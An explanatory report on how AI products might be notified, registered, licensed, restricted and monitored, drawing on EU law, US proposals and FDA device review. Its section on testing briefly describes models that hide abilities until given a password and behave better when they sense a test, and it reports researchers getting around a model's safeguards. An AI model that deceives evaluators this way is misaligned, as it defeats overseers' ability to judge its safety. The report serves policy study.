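# Approval and registration of AI products before release, limits on their internet access, and continuing risk assessment

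## What do approval, registration and continuing duties require?

Before an artificial intelligence (AI) product is released, the law may require its developer to tell an authority that it exists, enter it in an official record, or wait until the authority has examined evidence of its safety and approved it. After release, the law may restrict what the product does, require the developer to keep assessing its risks, or let the authority withdraw it from the market. Other industries have long had such rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields where firms commonly need government permission before they act. Most AI rules are only a few years old, and they differ widely between countries.

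### Model, product and company

A chatbot that anyone can open in a web browser involves a model, a product and the company that develops them. The model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that the company adjusts during training until they turn a typed question into a usable answer. The public cannot use the model alone, so the company builds a product around it by adding a web page, user accounts, filters that stop certain requests and perhaps a link to a search engine. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the product an "AI system". The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the user interface as an example of the parts that turn a model into a system.

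A rule can apply to the model, the product or the company. One model may run a public chatbot, a bank's help desk and a programming tool that another firm sells, and a rule on the model covers all of them. A rule on the product can reflect what that product is for. A rule on the company, such as a licence to develop models, covers everything it makes. The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A bank that uses the finished chatbot on its help desk is a "deployer" under the same article.

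Engineers and most policy writers use "deployment" in another sense, to mean making a model available for use. Deployment need not be public. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model. Anderljung and colleagues observe that internal deployment and small trials by paid testers blur the line between developing a model and releasing it.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer can't shut down those copies if something goes wrong. Weights can also leak. Anderljung and colleagues report that users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on several websites within a week of Meta offering it to approved researchers in February 2023.

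Much of the argument over regulation concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently, from translating a contract to writing software, whereas an older kind of model might only read X-rays. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply.

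Legislators have therefore based rules on the amount of computation used to train a model, which they can count. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of computer arithmetic, and a compute threshold is a total above which a rule applies. The EU has two. Guidelines from the European Commission use 10²³ FLOP as a marker for whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, the European Commission's *Article 51* text presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It then falls into a more strictly regulated class of models with "systemic risk", whose failures or misuse could cause harm across the whole EU market or society.

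### The instruments in order of power

Six instruments recur in laws and proposals. They can be ranked roughly by how much power they give the authority. The ranking is only rough because a light reporting duty after release may bind a company less than a strict approval before it.

Notification is the weakest requirement. The developer tells the authority that a model exists or is coming, but the authority cannot decide whether it launches. Suppose training the model behind the chatbot is expected to take 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, so notification may be due before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument, but the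 company can launch without waiting for an answer. If the company fails to notify it, the Commission can itself put the model in the stricter class once it finds out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of the most advanced models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Registration produces a lasting official record. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pattern in US law: a person or firm supplies specified information, often with a fee, generally before starting the activity, and updates it when the facts change. As an example of a sanction, the paper cites the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who agree to act for a foreign principal to register within ten days and before they start work, and punishes wilful breach with up to five years in prison. For AI, most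 proposals call for a government database with details of a model's architecture, size, training process and training data. An official checks that a model's entry is complete but cannot reject it because the model is unsafe. The proposals reviewed in the paper largely agree that the law should ban the use of unregistered models, so failing to register can still keep a model off the market.

Under an approval regime, which many writers call licensing or preclearance, a developer must submit evidence to an authority and may not release its product until the authority approves it. This reverses the usual legal position, in which a firm may sell anything the law does not forbid. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) therefore treats licensing as a variant of prohibition, since the activity is unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise. If the authority delays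 its decision, release remains illegal unless the statute sets a deadline after which the application counts as approved. The requirement can apply at deployment or earlier, at the start of development. Anderljung and colleagues consider the earlier point because a thief can steal a model before its release.

An authority may also limit what the product can do. The chatbot's abilities depend partly on its tool access, meaning whether the surrounding software lets the model search the web, run code or operate other systems. Anderljung and colleagues cite research in which a model with a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples performed much better than the same model unaided. A law could forbid web access or restrict the system to an allowlist of approved network addresses. Other limits concern the product's purpose. The AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work,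 except for medical or safety reasons, so a company that sold employers a chatbot with such a feature would break the law, however well the feature worked. Limits of this kind bind whoever builds or configures the product from launch onwards. They require no application, and the authority has to detect any breach.

Continuing duties last as long as the product is in use. A model's risks can change after launch as users discover new ways of prompting it, customers train it further on their own data, and developers connect it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat the risk assessment and revise the safeguards whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities appears. The AI Act requires routine "post-market monitoring", in which the provider collects and reviews experience with its system to see whether it needs correction. Other duties are triggered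 by an event, such as a "serious incident", which the Act defines as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that neglects these duties risks a fine or an order to fix the problem, but its chatbot stays online in the meantime.

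Under the AI Act, a "withdrawal" stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching anyone new, while a "recall" takes it back from organisations that already have it, or disables it. The authority has to initiate these measures. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Before making a request, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate safety measures, the Commission can make those binding instead. A recall can take effect within minutes for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but for an open-weight model it can stop further official downloads without removing the copies people already have.

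A country can choose any combination of measures from this list. The EU, for example, does not require approval for general-purpose models, but it does require notification and continuing work to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it can ask for a recall. The notification duty also covers open-source models with systemic risk.

### When the label misleads

A procedure's official name does not reliably show how strict it is. Guha and colleagues remark that regulators do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, and that some "registration" schemes work more like licences. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found the widest gap between two compulsory registers. China's "filing" works as approval before a service reaches the market, whereas the British government's register of the algorithms its departments use involves no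 review and does not restrict deployment. Guha and colleagues also argue that a duty to publish information that is extremely expensive to gather amounts to a licence or a ban, because it shuts out everyone who cannot afford it.

Executive Order 14409, which the US president issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, notes that the order expressly rules out interpreting it as mandatory licensing or preclearance. Whether such a review is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a developer that declines. If officials can withhold something else the company needs, such as a contract or an export permit, and the company expects them to do so, the review is a condition of release even if the text calls it voluntary.

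*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on frontier models, empowers anyone to block a release. Newspapers often describe such laws as safety regulation, which can overstate what they require by suggesting that somebody checks the model before release.

### Rules before release and liability afterwards

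Unlike liability, these instruments can apply before anyone has been harmed. Under liability alone, a company can release its chatbot when it likes, but anyone the chatbot injures can sue for compensation, which gives the company a reason to take care. This needs no new agency and does not delay harmless products. It works badly where the damage exceeds what the company could pay, where nobody can trace the damage to one product, or where money cannot repair it. Regulators' fines fall between the two approaches, because they don't require a victim to come forward but can be imposed only after a breach.

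General-purpose models made the choice urgent because they did not fit the earlier rules, which mostly depended on what software was used for, with one regime for medical software and another for credit scoring. Anderljung and colleagues give three further reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users keep finding ways around them. Capabilities also spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft, to people regulators cannot reach. If they are right about this last point, compensation and recall may both come too late in the worst cases.

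The objections to approval mostly concern the resources it requires and who can run it. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) argue that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria and standards for testing before release, which would take months if not years to establish. They also argue that licensing could concentrate the market in a few rich companies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, sees promise in approval because it makes companies responsible for vetting before release, but warns of "check-box certification" and of regulators who come to serve the firms they oversee. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who take licensing seriously, would limit it to the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate.

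They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before discovering some of what it can do. If he is right, an authority that decides before release has only partial evidence, however able its staff. That weakens the case for relying on approval alone, and is probably the best reason for keeping duties in force after release even where a country requires approval.

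### Three questions to put to any rule

The trigger for these requirements may be an amount of computation, a field of use such as policing, a demonstrated capability or a number of users. A computation threshold is easy to write into a statute, and a developer can estimate computation before training starts, but it measures danger only indirectly. Guha and colleagues warn in their 2023 brief that a company could build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and that small models can be powerful too. The AI Act allows for this by letting the European Commission amend the threshold and designate models below it on other grounds. The Commission lists evaluations of capabilities, the number of users and access to tools among those grounds.

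The developer, an outside auditor or a public official may make the decision, and responsibility often shifts between them during the process. Under the AI Act, the company determines whether its model has crossed the threshold, and the Commission rules on any request for an exception. An official who has to rely on the applicant's own tests is less independent than the statute suggests. Expertise is also scarce in government. The same brief reported that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs.

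Penalties for breaking these rules vary. Pi and colleagues found no enforcement penalties for the British register of government algorithms, while a foreign agent who wilfully fails to register in the United States can go to prison. Fines fall between the two, and a company can weigh a fine of 3% of turnover against the profit from launching early. It has no such choice if the chatbot must stay off the market until the authority approves it, provided that the authority can detect and stop an unlawful launch.

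## How would approval of a general-purpose model work?

Two proposals describe in some detail how a government could approve general-purpose models. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed what a licence might cover and when a developer would need one. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full procedure for the United States, run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would make a decision at the end of each phase. Most of its structure comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which examines every new type of aircraft before the manufacturer may sell it. No US law has adopted either proposal.

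### A licence to train or a licence to release

The more familiar kind of licence is for deployment, and a developer keeps it only while the model meets a set of safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this is enough, partly because a model could be stolen. A company may also keep its most powerful model private and use it to develop inventions that it then sells. The model would then affect the public without any authority having examined it. They therefore suggest that a development licence could complement the deployment licence. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

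Governments seldom require approval for work still in development, but there are precedents. In the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, assess who might gain access to them and accept inspections. In both cases the experiment itself can kill people, whereas a model does little harm until somebody uses or steals it. One could therefore argue that strict security rules would deal with the danger without giving officials a veto over research. That argument is weaker when a developer makes more use of its models internally before release.

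Anderljung and colleagues also warn that regulating too soon could lock in requirements before anyone understands the technology, and could burden safety research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a gradual route. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and in time they might need approval before starting, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. According to the paper, this would add little burden, because companies already assess risks when they plan such expensive runs. That is persuasive for sharing the assessment, but waiting for an official to accept it could burden a company much more.

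### From the first plan to the decision

Under *Certified Safe*, approval starts while engineers are still designing the model. The developer reports how much compute it plans to use, and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, goes through the full procedure. The agency could also require this of a smaller model with unusual features, such as a new architecture. No known model had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP when the proposal appeared in August 2024, so it was meant for the next generation of models.

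The developer then applies for permission to train. The application describes the model's architecture, training data and intended release, gives a timetable with the exact amount of compute, and explains the safety measures and the security of the data centre. The developer must also predict, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at each checkpoint, an intermediate version saved during training. A developer that overestimates performance pays for safeguards it does not need, while one that underestimates it risks a pause in training. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the reasoning before it gives permission.

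Much depends on whether anyone can make such forecasts. Researchers use "scaling laws" to predict a model's overall performance from the compute and data used to train it, and these work fairly well. *Certified Safe* acknowledges, however, that they do not necessarily predict when a particular ability will emerge, and regulators would be worried about particular abilities.

Once training begins, the agency compares each checkpoint with the forecast. If the results fall outside the margin, the developer has to revise its predictions and may have to strengthen its security. The board could halt a run that matched the best existing models after a third of its training and seemed likely to improve much further.

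During the several months of training, the agency and the developer agree on a "certification basis", which lists every requirement the finished model must meet before release, and on a plan for testing each one. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are very specific. For example, each emergency light in an airliner must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because of its unusual design. A requirement for a chatbot might set a maximum rate of biased answers on a standard test. If checkpoints suggest that the model will be able to operate websites by itself, the agency might add a condition that it obey the files that site owners use to tell automated programs to keep out.

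After training, the developer runs the tests and has to try to draw out the model's worst behaviour. If a requirement is too abstract to measure with a single score, the developer writes a safety case, an argument that divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim that a model will not help a novice make a pathogen might rest on evidence that it lacks the knowledge, that it refuses such requests, and that a separate filter blocks those it fails to refuse.

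The agency checks these results with full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the tests without announcing which ones, and adds private tests. *Certified Safe* justifies this with the case of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that lowered emissions only in the laboratory. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way, since researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. The developer could also get one model approved and release another. The proposal calls such substitution an unsolved problem, but considers secret large-scale training fairly easy to detect.

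If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat a large sample of the tests, or ask to release it under narrower conditions. Many developers would probably choose narrower conditions, which require no retraining. The final approval is a "model deployment card" that states exactly how the developer may release the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The agency might, for instance, let the developer run a chatbot on its own servers but not publish the weights. The card can also require outside monitoring and an emergency shutdown procedure.

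### Changes and withdrawal

The approval does not expire. Instead, the developer reports incidents, inspectors visit, and the agency and the developer repeat the tests as new techniques appear for drawing out a model's abilities. A developer that trains the model further to repair a flaw must tell the agency beforehand. The agency and the developer then repeat some of the tests, depending on the size of the change, usually while the model stays online. The agency can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the approval, much as the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024.

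*Certified Safe* relies heavily on the FAA's record, citing a total of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. It also reports that Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. The FAA has decades of experience and more than 1,400 people in its certification service, so a new AI agency would probably not do better at first. The proposal assumes that this agency could manage with a smaller staff because few companies can afford frontier training and each releases a new generation every one to two years. More applicants or faster releases would make that assumption doubtful.

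### Should the licence cover a model, a use or a company?

*Certified Safe* applies to the model and leaves the products that companies build on it to other rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers instead. They say this approach could support anything from disclosure duties to supervision as close as that of a nuclear power plant, and they do not advocate approval in particular. Their objections to regulating models or products still apply to any licensing scheme.

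A threshold based on training compute may miss some capable models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, although it could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and programming. Such models also do better with more computing time per question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

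A regulator would have to decide whether a model's training compute includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a run that crashed, or to try a technique that brought no improvement. Two states could decide differently, and companies would have a reason to favour whichever answer kept them below the approval threshold.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months and computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. If both trends continue, the cost of reaching that level falls about 250-fold in four years. The proposal cites a projection by Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, that the cost of matching the capabilities of a 2024 model at the threshold would fall from over $150 million that year to $1 million by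 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. The agency would then want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also lower it to catch efficient but dangerous models. *Certified Safe* suggests tiers as a partial remedy, with simple reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top.

Rules on uses avoid the problem of counting compute, but they place duties on people who may know little about the model. A bank that buys a chatbot cannot tell whether the model learned to deceive its testers during training. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill with duties for businesses that use AI in important decisions. On their reading, a firm might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their objection is partly to loose drafting,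 and limiting the rules to a short list of high-risk uses would avoid much of it. But such a list would not help with dangers present in the model before anyone chooses a use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that a rule on companies could apply to those that spend $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Company spending changes more slowly than models do, and legislators can follow it more easily. The rule could also cover risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a company that guards its algorithms carelessly. A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long dealt with that tactic in banking and labour law. A more serious weakness is that a smaller firm with a dangerous model would not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede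 that their approach will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading developers, and that they have no very good answer to this.

A company trigger determines which developers must apply, but an approval regime must also specify what needs approval. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a statute can define when the result is "new". They would have developers disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whatever the developer calls it. Regulators could require approval at the same points. The most workable design probably uses spending to identify the companies and a large expected gain in capability to start the review. Its drawback is that the developer would usually be the first to judge the size of the gain.

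### How often would the test be wrong?

Whatever the licence covers, approval would depend on tests that can miss dangerous models and flag safe ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 18 dangerous models, miss 2 and hold up 98 safe ones. Fewer than one in six of the 116 flagged models would be dangerous.

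The authority can move the pass mark. The table adds a more lenient and a stricter version of the test, also with invented figures.

| Test | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 80%, flags 5% of safe models | 16 | 4 | 49 |
| Original: catches 90%, flags 10% of safe models | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| Strict: catches 95%, flags 25% of safe models | 19 | 1 | 245 |

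Switching from the lenient test to the original one stops two more dangerous models and delays 49 more safe ones. Switching from the original test to the strict one stops only one more dangerous model and delays another 147 safe ones. That extra delay may be justified if the dangerous model could help someone start a pandemic, and unjustified if the worst it could do is write convincing spam. The length of the delay also matters, since it could mean a week of further questions or a year off the market.

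A threshold changes these figures because it determines which models the authority tests. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 models are above the threshold, including all 20 dangerous ones. The same test still stops 18 dangerous models and misses 2, but it now delays only 8 safe ones. If only 10 of the dangerous models are above the threshold, the test stops 9 of them, and 11 dangerous models reach the public, 10 of them untested. A poorly chosen threshold can therefore let through more dangerous models than a mediocre test applied to every model.

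Real regulators would not know the percentages in the table. *Certified Safe* asks for tests that reliably pass models that meet a requirement and fail those that do not, but it does not specify how accurate the tests must be. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, researchers need many models that they already know are dangerous. Drug regulators can draw on a century of recorded harm, and the FAA caps the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch at 0.0001. AI has no comparable record from which to calculate such a figure.

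### Why a clean result is weak evidence

In the original example, 20 of the 1,000 models are dangerous, compared with 2 of the 884 that pass. So passing is informative if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, including those whose dangers nobody has seen before. There are several reasons to doubt that it would.

Tests before release can miss rare failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the model, the failure would occur about 100 times a day. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for weak points and share the ones they find.

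A test measures what a model can do with particular tools and a particular amount of computing time. A model that fails a hacking task in ten minutes may succeed with ten hours and better tools. Testers can show that a model is able to do something, but when it fails they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or they have not found the right method. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

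Tests can also miss dangers that nobody anticipated. *Certified Safe* describes the list of requirements as perhaps the greatest obstacle to its own scheme, because regulators tend to assume that future harms will resemble past ones. Separate dangers can combine in ways that a list of individual requirements does not capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological threats and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass its own tests, but using them together could create serious risks. They conclude that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", and that safety usually depends on the systems and processes around the model.

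New evidence can arrive soon after a model's release, as a case from 2026 shows. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*, researchers at Amazon reportedly got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and had it perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things. Even a clear finding may not settle an approval decision, because the authority has to decide whether to judge a model by what it can do or by what it adds to what people can already get.

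Tests are still useful despite these limits. If a test shows that a model can help build a weapon, an authority has good reason to refuse or restrict it. If a test finds no dangerous capability, the authority has good reason to allow a limited release and monitor it, but much less reason to allow an irreversible step such as publishing the weights.

### The idea since 2024

Some researchers still support approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites *Certified Safe* and bases its proposal on the regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. Developers would have to argue that a model will be safe before they start developing it.

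The US took a different approach in 2026, with a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 that was to give the government up to thirty days with a model before its release. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that the process had no published criteria. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who had by then left the White House staff, called the result an involuntary approval regime. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass, and he expected officials to keep refusing general release until they had a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made a similar criticism when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

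The government had started to make decisions before it had what *Certified Safe* calls a certification basis. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds and deadlines while keeping the assessment methods classified, as export rules have long done for encryption. Developers would then know what to expect, but they couldn't train a model to pass the exact test.

Anthropic has since proposed a much narrower power. Its draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, The Business Times reported in October in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Most models would fall far below that threshold, but officials could use the power only if their tests revealed a danger of that size before release.

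## What does the approval of drugs and medical devices show?

People who want governments to approve AI models often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs and many medical devices may go on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress to create something like the FDA for AI. In 2026, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, called for FDA-like review. The FDA itself has been reviewing medical products that contain AI since 1995.

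### How an AI device reaches the US market

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical "device". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress excluded software for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living. It also excluded some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can check the basis of the advice. For software that counts as a device, the route to market depends mainly on risk.

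| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) premarket notification | Moderate risk, similar to an existing product | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no existing equivalent | Safeguards short of full approval are enough to control the risk |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |

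Most AI medical devices take the 510(k) route, which is called premarket notification. Despite that name, it works as approval, because the manufacturer has to wait for the FDA to agree that the new device is equivalent to an older one. The agency compares their intended use, technology and test performance. It does not necessarily ask whether either device helps patients, and the older one may itself have reached the market because it was similar to an even older device.

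A similar rule for general-purpose models would let a developer release a model after showing that it was no more dangerous than one already available. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in this way, arguing that other models could do the same things. Such a rule would be quick to apply, but many small, acceptable steps could lead to a model that no authority would have approved at the start.

Whatever route a device takes to market, its manufacturer also has continuing duties to register, report adverse events and maintain a quality system. If the device can connect to the internet, the manufacturer must plan how to find and fix security flaws after release.

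### Approving updates in advance

FDA review assumes that a device will stay much as it was when officials examined it. A significant change generally requires a new submission. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of evidence on medical AI, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the FDA-authorised AI devices in radiology had received software updates.

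To deal with devices that change after release, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess each one, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission, as long as they follow the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

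The plan for a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again to make the program look for tumours as well.

Advance permission would help with some changes to a general-purpose model. A developer could get permission to repair a filter or train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, without the notice to the agency that *Certified Safe* proposes for each change. It would help less with a training run meant to make the model more capable, because the developer cannot list in advance the abilities that might appear.

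### Narrow tools and general-purpose models

The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices at the latest count, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the FDA's list, gives the same total for the list's update of 4 September 2026 and dates the most recent decision to 29 June. The true number is probably higher, since the FDA finds these devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that its list is incomplete. MedTech Dive reports that the agency authorised 331 of them in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

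GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from the lead author's company, describes a study that counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, 76.5% of them in radiology. The lead author suggests that radiology was ready for AI because it already had digital images in common formats. Of the 740 companies with an authorised device, 502 had only one, and the 13 with the most devices held 17.3% of the total. Clearance has evidently not kept small firms out, which weakens the fear that licensing would leave the market to a few rich companies. Most of these small firms, however, took a route much cheaper than a drug trial.

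None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA can still evaluate a narrow product built on a broad model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a tool, cleared in September, that uses a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) to mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The manufacturer had to support that one use, which is much easier than showing that the underlying model is safe for every use.

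A medical chatbot is harder to review because patients can ask it anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency finds it difficult to confine their intended use. The FDA is considering whether to assess them somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that developers would first test a product's clinical knowledge, communication and safety behaviour, and then confirm the results in a clinical setting. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.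 The FDA has reviewed AI for longer than any other regulator, but it has not yet settled how to test a general-purpose product for use in one field.

Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some diagnostic software from review if the manufacturer had clearance for a similar device and a robust plan for monitoring the new one (Serebrov, 2026, *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*). The agency refused on 1 April 2026, citing differences in performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when a changed device became less safe (AuntMinnie, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). The FDA's log, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a further Federal Register notice about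 exemption for these products on 16 September. The refusal is a warning for proposals to regulate AI companies instead of models, because a company's good record did not persuade the FDA that its next product would work.

The FDA has been more permissive elsewhere. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* (2026) describes guidance from January that lets more software reach the market without review, including some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The previous guidance required such programs to offer a list of recommendations.

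### What happened after clearance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. An FDA recall can mean either correcting a device where it is or removing it. Some devices had several recalls, bringing the total to 182. Of these, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 44 concerned delays or loss of function.

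Seventy-nine of the recall events, or 43.4%, came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is a share of recalls rather than of devices, and the study estimates that 96.6% of devices went a year without a recall and 91.8% went five years. The comparison with other devices is less striking than it looks because many AI devices were only a few years old in 2024. Any late recalls were still to come, which raises the share of early ones.

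Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly, but the companies may also sell more units and so discover more faults. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers, though the spokesperson did not identify an error.

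Another study from 2025, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered clearances up to July 2023 and found recalls for 5.8% of devices, a lower rate than for 510(k) devices without AI. Both findings can be true, because AI devices may need recalls less often but sooner. The study also shows that the public can learn little from the FDA's clearance summaries, since only 6.1% reported safety risks and most did not describe the design of any study.

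Later work makes the link with clinical testing look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Devices with missing information about a study had a hazard of recall 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

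Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the medical AI products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. A chatbot is more like the software-only products, so the overall recall rate for medical AI is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would need correction.

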